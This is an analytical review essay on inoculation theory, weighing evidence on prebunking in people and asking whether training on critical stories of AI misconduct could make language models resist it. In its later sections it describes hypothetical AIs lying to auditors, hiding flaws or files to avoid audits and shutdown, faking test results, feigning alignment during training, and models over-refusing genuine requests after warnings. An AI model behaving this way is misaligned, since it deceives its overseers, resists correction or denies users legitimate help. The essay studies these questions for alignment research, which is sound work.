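The clearest success for the game came from India. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people there, and the reanalysis confirmed a gain of 0.45 standard deviations in discrimination. But the study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so people would have seemed to improve if the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for half of them, and found no change in discrimination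 or bias. Even participants who saw the sets in the original order showed no gain in discrimination, so easier headlines don't obviously explain the earlier gain. The headlines were also older by then, and the new sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

Seabrooke and colleagues are quick to dismiss some results that favour the game. In a Swedish classroom study of 516 pupils, average discrimination rose from .87 to .91. They call this rise negligible because its standardised effect size was 0.06. But the same table lists an effect size of 0.17 for a slightly smaller rise in the first Bad News study, so the two figures are probably not on the same scale. A better reason for caution is that the Swedish study, too, had no control group.

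Bad News may need to give players feedback. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues on 2,558 people, some participants played the game and then did exercises that told them whether their judgements were right. They became very slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, while people who only played did not improve. Their tendency to answer "false" also grew less, by 0.16 compared with 0.35 for those who only played. People who learn that they rejected a true story have a reason to be more careful with the next one, and Bad News itself doesn't give players that information.

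### Meta-analyses that disagree

On the evidence from the games alone, increased suspicion is a better explanation than improved judgement. Other syntheses cover more kinds of prebunking, and their results conflict.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments on both games and videos. Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, two of the leading advocates of inoculation, co-wrote it. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also used signal detection, but covered many treatments besides inoculation, including media literacy lessons and writing letters to elderly relatives. An earlier synthesis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention,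 and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), combined published results instead of reanalysing individual answers.

| Synthesis | Evidence | Discrimination | Lean towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | 5 papers on two games; 17,867 people | No clear gain over controls | Increased |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 inoculation experiments; 37,025 people | Improved | No increase |
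| Sun and colleagues | 30 experiments on many treatments; 30,530 people | No gain from inoculation | Increased |
| Lu and colleagues | 42 inoculation studies; 42,530 people | Improved | Not separated out |

Only a small part of the preprint by Sun and colleagues concerns inoculation, so it contradicts Simchon and colleagues less directly than it appears to. According to its supplement, 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received an inoculation. In the extended analysis, 4,177 of the 30,530 had, including 1,466 who also received feedback. The inoculated people in the main analysis discriminated no better than controls, with a difference of 0.002 and an interval from −0.127 to 0.144. They leaned slightly more towards "false", by 0.104, with an interval that starts just above zero.

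A technical choice may have made the inoculation sample smaller than necessary. Sun and colleagues turned every rating into a plain "true" or "false". On scales with an odd number of points, they treated the middle answer as missing and dropped participants with missing answers. This removed more than a quarter of the participants. The Bad News studies mostly use seven-point scales, so the rule probably removed many of their participants. The preprint is therefore better evidence about media literacy lessons than about inoculation.

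It also found that paying people for correct answers improved discrimination by about 0.2 without making them more suspicious. Payment doesn't teach people anything about fake news, so part of the problem must be that they don't bother to use the judgement they already have.

The synthesis by Simchon and colleagues has far more data on inoculation than its rivals, and it also has a statistical advantage. Some Bad News tests have only two true headlines, so each person's discrimination score is very noisy, which makes the standardised effect look smaller. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates individuals, experiments and the overall effect together and gives less weight to scores based on few answers. Such a model could detect a small improvement that would be hard to see if each person were scored separately.

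However, no model can correct a flaw that all the experiments share. Stafford credits the synthesis for its preregistration, open data and open code, but notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. They are therefore not fully independent evidence. If the group's fakes tend to carry clearer signs of manipulation than real misinformation does, people could learn to pick them out without getting any better at judging the news. Stafford doesn't claim that this happened, and says the result made inoculation seem more likely to work.

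The critics also have a stake in the argument, because Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham have developed a rival treatment in which people practise on many examples and get feedback instead of learning rules about techniques. So neither side is a neutral judge of the other's choices. This doesn't make the critics' statistics wrong, and other laboratories have confirmed the main result.

One of those choices is what to count as a mistake. In the consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden and colleagues define misinformation to include claims that are true but misleading. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The facts were correct, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had caused the death. A reader who marks this headline down has done well on a test of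 spotting manipulation but made an error on a test of judging truth. A technique-based treatment could easily improve one score and worsen the other.

Lu and colleagues' synthesis reports better discernment but doesn't settle the question. Of its 42 studies, 31 measured how credible people found misinformation, 26 measured the credibility of real information, and only 12 reported how well people told them apart. Seabrooke and colleagues examined the studies shared by this synthesis and the 2023 reanalysis, and found that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news as well. More studies can't settle the question if they leave out true items. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 85,373 people, measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it, and greater suspicion would improve both outcomes.

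### Results that depend on the treatment

Some of the most useful evidence comes from inoculation researchers who tested several treatments side by side. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) made six short videos and tested them in two preregistered experiments with about 1,600 people each. Three videos dealt with polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The other three dealt with faults in argument: whataboutism, moving the goalposts and the straw man (refuting a distorted version of what an opponent said). A control group watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated how manipulative they found a set of social media posts, some of them harmless.

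All six videos made people rate the relevant manipulative posts as more manipulative. Only two, on polarisation and the straw man, clearly improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from harmless ones. The video on moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust both kinds of post. The results for the other three are ambiguous, because ratings of harmless posts did not change noticeably but the gap between ratings of the two kinds did not clearly widen. Van der Linden is one of the researchers on this study, so hostility towards the method is unlikely to explain the mixed result.

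This makes a single answer for all inoculation unlikely. A straw man argument has a definite structure that a short video can explain, and a fair argument lacks it. Moving the goalposts is harder to recognise from one post, since the viewer would need to know what standard was set before. Perhaps a treatment improves judgement when the technique it warns about distinguishes bad content from good, and otherwise mostly teaches distrust. Biddlestone and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also account for the problem with Bad News, where players learn to notice emotional and polarising language that also appears in ordinary news.

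*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found an even narrower benefit. Participants judged true and false statements that either supported climate action or argued for delay. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delay, by 0.11 standard deviations. It made no meaningful difference to their judgement of true statements, or of false statements in favour of action. It is encouraging that people did not become suspicious of everything, but the analysis was exploratory, and a small effect on one of four kinds of statement offers little protection.

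People may also need help turning recognition of a technique into better judgement of truth. Pennycook and colleagues (2024) paired inoculation with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether content is true. According to the Instagram study by van der Linden and colleagues, the combination can improve how well people spot techniques and tell true content from false. This fits the result for payment. If people often fail to apply what they know, a lesson about manipulation will work better with a prompt to use it.

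### Decay and boosters

Most inoculation studies, including 35 of the 42 in Lu and colleagues' synthesis, test people straight after the treatment. Studies with later tests suggest that the protection fades unless it is renewed. According to the consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, the effect on ratings of misinformation lasts a week or more, or three months or more for people who get a *booster*, a brief reminder of the original lesson.

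Testing alone can act as a booster. In the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, the effect of Bad News had almost vanished after nine weeks, except among people who had rated headlines several times in between. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data and found that the game had never improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. It had made them more inclined to rate headlines as false, and that tendency faded unless repeated tests sustained it.

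Protection seems to fade mainly because people forget the lesson. The Instagram study's discussion of earlier work identifies memory as a leading predictor of how long protection lasts, and adds that the effects of short lessons about one technique tend to last longer than those of broad lessons about several. *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a research summary from Faunalytics, reports that short videos work as well as long ones, and that the protection is modest and fades fairly quickly without reinforcement. McGuire had expected people's motivation to defend their beliefs to matter too. If forgetting is the main cause, inoculation looks more like ordinary teaching than a vaccine, and reviewing the lesson is the natural remedy.

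The Instagram result is an exception, with no visible decay after five months. The lesson was short and covered a single technique, which may have made it easy to remember. But far fewer people answered the later poll in the treated group than in the control group (244 against 432), and those who did may have been the ones who cared most about the subject.

### What is reasonably certain about people

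Inoculation reliably makes people rate misinformation as less credible soon afterwards, and a short video can teach them to recognise a manipulation technique. Both sides of the dispute could accept these findings, because extra suspicion alone would lower the ratings and produce some of the recognition.

Some inoculation treatments probably improve discrimination, but this has not been established for inoculation in general. Bad News on its own probably does little to improve discrimination and often makes people more suspicious. The evidence is stronger for certain videos and for treatments that include feedback, although the gains are mostly small. An independent laboratory could do a lot to settle the question by testing people on many real headlines, with equal numbers of true and false ones, and using a proper control group.

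There is even less evidence about behaviour. One experiment found that inoculated people liked and shared less misinformation in an imitation social media feed, but van der Linden and colleagues describe the record of such experiments as mixed. On Instagram, the treated group clicked a link about inoculation in 0.31% of showings, compared with 0.11% for the control group. Those clicks measure curiosity about the subject and give little evidence of whether the same people would resist a false story they wanted to believe.

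## What would have to match for the analogy to hold?

Findings about people carry over to language models only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) borrows useful terms from John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities, and the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences. The *neutral analogy* covers features of the familiar case that may or may not have a match in the other. Here the familiar case is a person, and the feature in doubt is resistance to later attacks.

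Counting similarities is a poor way to test an analogy, because many of them are irrelevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse asked whether the shared features cause the feature in doubt, and whether the new case lacks an essential part of that cause. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

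Hesse's test is awkward to apply to inoculation because psychologists don't agree about what causes resistance in people. McGuire thought it was threat, but later experiments have not shown that resistance reliably increases with threat. A model with nothing like a sense of threat might therefore still behave like an inoculated person. The evidence is better that refuting some arguments also protects people against others, so this is the most important effect to look for in a model.

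### The parts side by side

| Part in people | Nearest counterpart in a model | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing belief | The alignment prior of a base model, or the trained habits of a finished assistant | Absent at the start of pretraining; present in some form after post-training |
| Threat | A warning that an argument or situation may lead the model astray | The warning exists; whether it motivates anything is unknown |
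| Weakened attack | A failure story that states the AI's justification | The story exists; what would make it "weak" for a model is unknown |
| Refutation | A passage explaining why the justification fails | Exists |
| Practice at counterarguing | Objections that the model writes out while reasoning | Absent from ordinary pretraining; possible later |
| Later attack | A persuasive prompt, a tempting situation or further training | All three exist, but only the prompt closely resembles McGuire's attacks |

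The analogy is weakest in assuming an existing belief to protect. McGuire's students began near the top of the agreement scale, whereas a base model starts pretraining with no belief to defend and doesn't reliably acquire one by the end. On questions with one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary base model that Tice and colleagues tested chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is close to guessing. For such a model, a failure story is more information about how AIs behave rather than an attack on a belief it already holds.

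A similar gap appears in teaching people to use AI. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes letting learners experience AI mistakes in a controlled setting, but acknowledges that this develops a new skill, knowing when to trust an AI, whereas classical inoculation protects an existing attitude. Failure stories in pretraining would also have to develop something new. Stories added after some post-training would be a closer match, because by then the assistant has habits worth protecting.

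Threat is easy to state in a prompt but hard to identify in a model. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) translates both parts of an inoculation message into a prompt. The threat is a statement that a text may hide malicious intent, and the refutational preemption is a language model's analysis of that intent. This is a sensible translation of the message, but threat in McGuire's sense occurs in the reader. A warning could improve a model's answers without any such threat, just by specifying what to look for.

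"Weakened" is ambiguous too. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that 5–10% of fine-tuning tokens be false claims, each labelled false and paired with a correction. It calls these small doses, meaning a small amount of text, whereas McGuire's attacks were weak because they were not persuasive enough to overcome the reader's defences. A developer could include a few stories with excellent arguments for deception, or many with feeble ones, and the theory is much more about the strength of the arguments than the number of stories.

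Practice has no good counterpart in pretraining. The model predicts every word of a refutation, but after each prediction, right or wrong, the training text supplies the correct word, so the process is closer to copying out an answer than composing one.

### Three kinds of later attack

A persuasive prompt is the closest match to what McGuire's students faced. A user might argue that lying to an auditor is justified because the audit is unfair. If the model has learned why such arguments fail, it should be less likely to agree.

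However, models can act on claims they reject, so agreement is not the only thing that matters. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate the credibility of 196 false notices, and then to act on them using simulated tools, for example by making a payment. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower on a seven-point scale. Asking the models only for their opinions would have missed this.

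Asking for the opinion also changed what the models did. Without the rating step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average. This complicates the design Fransen and colleagues recommend for people, which measures belief before and after the attack. In a model, the first measurement may provide some of the protection that the experimenter credits to the treatment.

A model can be tempted to misbehave without anyone arguing for it. It may discover that it can avoid a shutdown by hiding a file, or finish a task sooner by faking a test result. Any justification has to come from the model's own reasoning, and it may act without one. The early experiments didn't test this kind of situation in people either. McGuire cautioned that the students had read authoritative-sounding messages full of factual arguments, and that it would be risky to assume the same results for pressure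 from friends or from an authority figure in the room.

This kind of pressure also affects models. When users in Kanaan and colleagues' study forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without requesting the harmful action, the rate of harmful actions fell to 54% of its original level. Much of the pressure had come from the user's instruction, and refuting the notice would not address that.

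Further training is the least like persuasion. A person can hear an argument and reject it, but training adjusts a model's parameters directly, whether or not the model would have produced an objection. "Resistance" here means that earlier behaviour survives the adjustment, which it can do under some kinds of training and not others. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their pretraining text persisted through ordinary post-training, but the text did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of unsafe behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

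It isn't clear that developers should want this last kind of resistance, because they rely on further training to correct a model's faults, and a model that resisted harmful changes might also resist corrections. Tice and colleagues mention the related worry that a model might recognise that it is in training and pretend to be aligned to preserve its own preferences. Of the behaviours researchers discuss, this may be the closest to a person guarding a belief, and researchers hope to prevent it.

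### The model learns the misconduct too

The main disanalogy comes from how pretraining works. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *xₜ* is the token that actually comes next, and the sum runs over every token in the text. The loss is small when the model gave those tokens high probabilities. It is calculated the same way for tokens that describe a lie and tokens that condemn it.

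Suppose a story consists of a description of misconduct, *D*, followed by criticism, *C*. The loss then splits into two parts:

*L* = −log *p*(*D*) − log *p*(*C* | *D*)

When a story shows an AI hiding a flaw and then criticizes it, training reduces the loss on both the AI's words and the criticism. The criticism gives the model something more to learn, but the loss on the AI's words is the same as if the story had ended without it, so training still makes those words more likely. If the model gives them a probability of 0.2, they contribute 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 reduces their contribution to 0.69.

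Unlike a language model in training, a person who reads about a fraud and then an explanation of why it was wrong does not practise writing the fraudster's part.

Placing a warning *W* before the story changes the terms to −log *p*(*W*) − log *p*(*D* | *W*), so the model learns to predict misconduct after a warning. Its predictions about AIs in other texts could in principle stay the same. But the same parameters handle both kinds of text, so the model may also learn to predict misconduct in texts without a warning. Experiments on labelled text could test whether this happens.

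The loss also explains why a story can improve recognition without improving conduct. To predict the criticism, the model has to recognize what was wrong in the description. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard loss trains understanding and generation together, and proposes separating them. Its method switches off the loss for risky words but leaves them in view, so the model can use them to predict the harmless words that follow but is never trained to produce them.

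They tested the method by continuing to train a small model, OLMo 1B, on about 4 billion tokens, around 212 million of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. After ordinary training, the model produced significantly more toxic text, but its internal activations became a better guide to whether a comment was toxic. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve the activations in this way. With the loss switched off for toxic words, the activations improved even more than in ordinary training, and the model produced much less toxic text.

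Another experiment used facts about invented authors, with the loss switched off for the authors' names. The resulting model gave a name in about 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training. The method also lowered the share of questions answered fully correctly, from 28% to 21%.

Applied to failure stories, this method would let a model learn from the criticism without learning to write the misconduct. This is closer than anything in ordinary pretraining to vaccination with a virus that cannot reproduce. But Wang and colleagues worked with toxic language and names, which are easy to mark word by word. Every sentence of a scheming AI's reasoning may look respectable, which would make it hard to decide where to turn off the loss.

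### What a model could learn anyway

The best reply to the loss argument is that a model learns patterns it can continue in new settings, rather than merely storing the texts it has seen. If many texts state a justification for deceiving people and then expose its flaw, the model may learn that objections tend to follow such justifications. Later, when its own reasoning begins to justify a lie, an objection would be a likely continuation. This would be a form of resistance that requires neither a sense of threat nor an existing belief.

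The order of events in the text would matter a great deal. In many stories, the AI justifies misbehaving, does it, and only then meets with disapproval. A model that continued this pattern would misbehave and then express regret. To prevent the misbehavior, the objection has to come after the justification and before the act.

Post-training could also supply the missing practice. Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can reward them when that reasoning leads to good conduct. A model that repeatedly raises an objection and then declines to cheat has done something fairly close to counterarguing. Kutasov and colleagues succeeded with examples that included reasoning about values, which suggests that such practice may work. But if post-training is enough by itself, the earlier stories may add nothing.

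This reply shows only that inoculation is possible, and it abandons much of McGuire's explanation. A model that had learned to answer bad justifications with objections would behave like an inoculated person, but the cause could be quite different. The similar behavior may be enough for a developer. But a different cause would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the human evidence to predict how long protection lasts or how strong the attack in a story should be, because those predictions depend on why inoculation works.

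### One story told four ways

Suppose an AI is checking code that another AI wrote for a data centre, and it finds a flaw that would let intruders in. Reporting the flaw will trigger an audit, which may lead people to restrict the first AI as well. Tice and colleagues used a scenario like this to generate training documents in which the AI either reports the flaw or lies.

In the bare version, the story ends when the AI declares the code safe, so the text contains an attack without a defence. The attack is stronger if the text also gives the AI's reasons, as the misconduct documents from Tice and colleagues do. The researchers instructed the models writing these documents to explain why the AI took its action and why it would not take the alternative, which in a story about lying produces a case against honesty.

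The version with a disclaimer puts the same text under a sentence saying that the AI's behaviour was unacceptable. Komissarov treats merely telling students that AIs make things up as a supportive defence, but a disclaimer doesn't seem to be one, because it gives no reasons for being honest. It is more like a forewarning, which announces a danger without refuting anything. A disclaimer may change little. One of the misconduct documents says that it is a cautionary case study and doesn't endorse deception, but then explains at length why a rational AI might hide its abilities from evaluators.

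The version with a critical analysis is the closest match to a refutational defence. The AI still lies, but the text then examines its reasoning. The AI had thought that an audit would take up its time and limit its freedom, and that the flaw might never be found. According to the analysis, people can rely on a checker only if it reports flaws even when doing so is against its interests, and intruders can still get in through an undiscovered flaw.

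In the last version, the AI has the same thoughts, sees what is wrong with them and reports the flaw. This is also a refutational defence if the AI answers the argument for lying. If it only reflects on how much it values honesty, the story is closer to a supportive defence.

Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour include both kinds. In one, a passage from a thriller, an escaped AI works out a case for seizing control and then finds that the plan leads to perpetual conflict. In another, which uses the code-checking scenario, the text states explicitly that the AI never considered lying to win more autonomy for AIs. A textbook chapter falls in between, because its section on why the AI rejects a secret back door lists the harms of the act but hardly engages with the reasons for it. The benefit that Tice and colleagues found from these documents therefore can't be attributed to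 one kind of defence or the other.

The last version looks best for a developer, since the objection comes before the act and the AI sets a good example. But that good example makes it a poor test of the analogy, because a model that then behaves well may have learned from the refutation or just copied the AI in the story. The critical analysis separates these explanations, because its AI behaves badly while its argument favours honesty. If a model trained on it became more honest, imitating the AI could not be the reason.

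### Predictions that could separate the explanations

A model might improve after reading critical failure stories for reasons other than inoculation. It might have learned facts about misconduct, or become more cautious about everything. It might also get worse by imitating the AIs in the stories. The table assumes that those AIs misbehave, as in the version with a critical analysis.

| Test | Inoculation | Imitation | Added knowledge | General caution |
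|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct with a new justification | Resists it | More likely to commit it | Recognises it, but may still commit it | Resists it |
| Critical stories added to positive ones | Less misconduct | More misconduct | Less misconduct only if the stories supply missing facts | Less misconduct |
| A larger dose | Helps, then harms | Harms more and more | Helps, then levels off | More and more refusals |
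| Legitimate tasks that look similar | Completes them | Mostly completes them | Completes them | Refuses many |

To match McGuire's experiments with arguments that nobody had refuted, a test would have to use a justification that none of the stories answered, such as a claim that deceiving the auditor would protect a third person. Changing only the act would not be enough, because a model that has read why it should not hide a software flaw to avoid an audit could apply the same reply to hiding a financial error. Even if the model passed, it would have to be compared with a model trained on positive stories, because Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs also improved choices in scenarios that no document had covered.

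That comparison is the most useful of the four tests if the positive stories match the critical ones in length, subject and number. Existing comparisons don't meet this standard. Tice and colleagues found that their short, targeted documents worked better than public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. But the novels were mostly plot and scenery, and the targeted documents covered the same dangers as the test questions, so either difference could explain the result.

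Experimenters should also train some models on a mixture of positive and critical stories, because in McGuire's one-session experiment refutation helped against new arguments only when students also read supportive arguments. If models resemble people in this way, a mixture should work better against new justifications than the same amount of either kind of story alone. If models simply imitate the characters, the misbehaving AIs in the critical stories should reduce the benefit of the positive ones.

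The dose test is harder to interpret. Inoculation implies that an attack can be too strong for its refutation, so experimenters should vary how persuasive the AI's justification is while keeping the reply the same, and separately vary the number of stories. If a few stories helped and many did harm, that would fit inoculation, but it would also fit a mixture of knowledge and imitation, in which additional stories taught the model fewer new facts while the bad examples accumulated. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, as the toxic text increased from 20 million to 320 million tokens, the model became steadily better at recognising toxicity and also more likely to produce it.

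Over-refusal is the equivalent of the suspicion that Bad News seems to cause. Kanaan and colleagues tested for it by pairing each false notice with a genuine one. A short warning reduced one model's rate of harmful actions (Gemini-3.6-Flash) from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests the model completed from 89% to 48%.

The signal detection formulas for headlines also work here if every failure to act counts as a refusal. The warning raised the model's refusals of false notices from 71% to 93%, making it safer against them, but also raised its refusals of genuine notices from 11% to 52%. The model became worse at telling which requests to refuse, with *d′* falling from about 1.8 to 1.4, and much more inclined to refuse overall, with *c* moving from 0.34 to −0.76.

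Inoculation theory does not rule this out, and it often happens in people. The requirement that it not happen comes from developers, who need an assistant that has read about an AI faking an audit to still help an accountant prepare for one. Researchers have to include such requests in an experiment to distinguish a resistant model from an overcautious one.

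## Can language models be inoculated against falsehoods?

Researchers have applied inoculation theory to language models, mostly to make them reject false claims, recognise disinformation and refuse to act on fraudulent messages. None of these experiments uses stories about AI, but some separate the warning from the refutation, and the better ones include true items, which many studies of people left out.

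### A call to immunise models

*Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation*, a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, responds to a large test of medical misinformation by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai. Van der Linden is a leading advocate of prebunking for people. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes both pieces.

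Omar and colleagues gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. Some claims came from social media and some from simulated cases that doctors had checked. Others were single false recommendations inserted into real hospital discharge notes. Each prompt appeared once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as a slippery slope or circular reasoning. The models were most easily fooled by claims in authoritative clinical prose, and most of the fallacies made them less likely to accept a claim.

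That second result is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the same treatment on models as on people. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to notice bad arguments, but these models already tended to discount claims that came with bad arguments. They accepted plain false statements written in a trustworthy style, and training them to spot straw men would not help with that.

Van der Linden and Kyrychenko propose a different method, inoculation prompting. As HealthExec quotes them, a developer would tell the model to produce misinformation and then fine-tune it on false health claims. The model should learn what health misinformation is and, when later prompted to be helpful, be more likely to answer truthfully or challenge a false claim. Despite the name, this training leaves out refutation, the part of an inoculation that produced most of the resistance in McGuire's experiments. They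 report no experiment of their own to test the proposal.

"Immunisation" also covers two problems, because a model may repeat a falsehood it learned in training or one a user has just supplied. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, which discusses the same study, traces the risk to incorrect health information in the training data, whereas Omar and colleagues put their false claims in the prompts. A treatment for one problem may have no effect on the other.

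### Training on false claims and corrections

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* proposes model immunization, the closest thing to a classical inoculation. The researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checking sources and paired each with a correction. They then fine-tuned four small models on a mixture of these pairs and 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples.

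The tests used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 200 false claims that were not in the training set. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the share of false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by only half a point. Three of the four models improved their rejection rate by exactly 31.5 points, or 63 of the 200 claims. This match is surprising for separately trained models and is a good reason to replicate the study.

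The improvement carried over to other subjects, but less strongly. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political ones. The paper doesn't give the untrained models' rejection rate for each subject, but their overall rate was about 46%, so some of the effect probably transferred.

It is harder to say what transferred. Learning facts about vaccines doesn't teach a model about elections, so the transfer must come from something more general. The researchers suggest that misinformation has a recognisable style, including vague attributions ("some experts believe"), invented citations and false balance, which the model learns to reject. But a simple habit of answering "that is false" would also transfer to new subjects, probably even better.

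The experiment can't separate these explanations, because neither the false claims in the training set nor the 200 test claims had true counterparts. A model that rejected every claim would score 100%. In signal detection terms, the test measures hits (false claims rejected) but not false alarms (true claims rejected). If the untrained models also rejected 10% of true claims, a shift in response bias alone could produce the whole gain on false claims, and it would raise the rejection of true claims to about 32%.

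The TruthfulQA results are somewhat reassuring, since a model can't answer a question accurately through blanket refusal alone. But the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, so a model that tends to deny things has an advantage on this benchmark too. The stable MMLU score shows that the models kept their general knowledge, but not whether they would accept a true statement about vaccines from a user. The researchers list this among the open risks, and suggest that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

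Another problem is that the researchers compared the immunised models with the original ones, not with models fine-tuned on the 30,609 ordinary questions alone, so some of the gain could come from fine-tuning in general. They also had no group that learned the corrections without the false claims, which is the comparison McGuire would have wanted. If a model improved just as much from reading true statements about vaccines, the falsehoods would have contributed nothing.

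They did vary the dose for one model, Mistral-7B:

| False claims in the mix | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The researchers recommend 5–10%, because the gains level off after that while general knowledge declines. This fits the vaccine analogy, in which too large a dose does harm, but it fits ordinary learning just as well. Between 10% and 20%, the model rejected slightly more false claims without becoming more accurate on TruthfulQA, as we would expect if it were becoming more inclined to reject claims in general. These differences are too small to be strong evidence, though. The fall in TruthfulQA, for example, amounts to about three questions.

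### Does a refutation add anything to a warning?

Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a genuine one, so their results can show whether a defence also makes models distrust genuine notices. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments and looked much like ordinary scams. The other 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures.

The researchers placed one of several messages in the prompt. One was a simple forewarning. Two were *prebunks*, which combined a warning with misleading examples and refutations of them. The examples in one prebunk read like news reports, while those in the other were instructions to the reader, like the attacks. The control was an unrelated message of similar length. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action and how often it completed the genuine requests.

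| Model | Unrelated text | Forewarning | Prebunk, reports | Prebunk, instructions | Genuine requests: no defence → forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 89% → 48% |

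The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B, which complied with nearly every request. For Gemma-2-9B, the benefit may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the rate of harmful actions was 83% with no added text and the unrelated message raised it slightly.

Neither prebunk beat the forewarning on any model, although both included a warning. On LLaMA, both did significantly worse than the forewarning. This is nearly the opposite of McGuire's finding that his students got most of their protection from the refutation and that adding a warning helped little.

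Perhaps the models already knew enough about scams from pretraining and the warning only prompted them to use that knowledge, in which case the examples were just extra text. The examples may also have been poor. The report-style ones seem to have come from an automatic generator set to write misleading stories. The researchers checked 150 of its accepted stories and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none clearly false. A prebunk built on such stories "refutes" claims that are mostly true. However, the instruction-style examples don't have this fault, and they did no better.

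The forewarning also reduced genuine actions, much more in some models than in others. With Gemma-2-27B, harmful actions fell by 20 points and genuine ones by 7, a trade-off many developers would accept. With LLaMA, the reductions were 22 and 18 points. LLaMA's *d′*, calculated from its actions using the signal detection formulas, fell from about 1.1 to 0.7, so the model became more reluctant to act on anything and worse at choosing when to act. Gemini showed a more extreme version of the same pattern, as described earlier.

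### Better judgement without better conduct

The results were better for the models' ratings than for their actions. On these notices, the forewarning and both prebunks improved every model's ability to rate genuine notices above false ones, with the area under the curve rising by 0.02 to 0.20. Qwen3-14B continued to make the payments even though its ratings improved.

A separate experiment by Kanaan and colleagues found much less improvement. Three models, two of which also appear in the table, rated stories from the automatic generator alongside genuine information from public agencies. Most messages changed the models' response bias more than their discrimination. Examples from the generator, examples its filter had rejected and even an unrelated message each moved LLaMA's bias by about 0.3 but changed its area under the curve by less than 0.005. An unrelated message also made Gemma-2-27B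 more suspicious, lowering its ratings of genuine items more than its ratings of generated ones.

There were exceptions. The forewarning raised Gemma's area under the curve by 0.061, and examples from real fact-checks raised it by 0.072, but examples from the generator lowered it by 0.072. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest clear gain came from a general instruction to be sceptical, with no examples. Examples on a different topic from the test items did about as well as examples on the same topic, probably because the content of the examples hardly mattered, given how little they added. In people, the same result would be a hopeful sign of broad protection.

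This experiment is weak evidence that prebunking only makes models suspicious. "Discrimination" here means the ability to tell machine-written stories from agency guidance. Most of the generated stories the researchers checked were true or unverifiable, so a model that rated them as credible as official guidance was often right. The results were better for the notices that were actually false.

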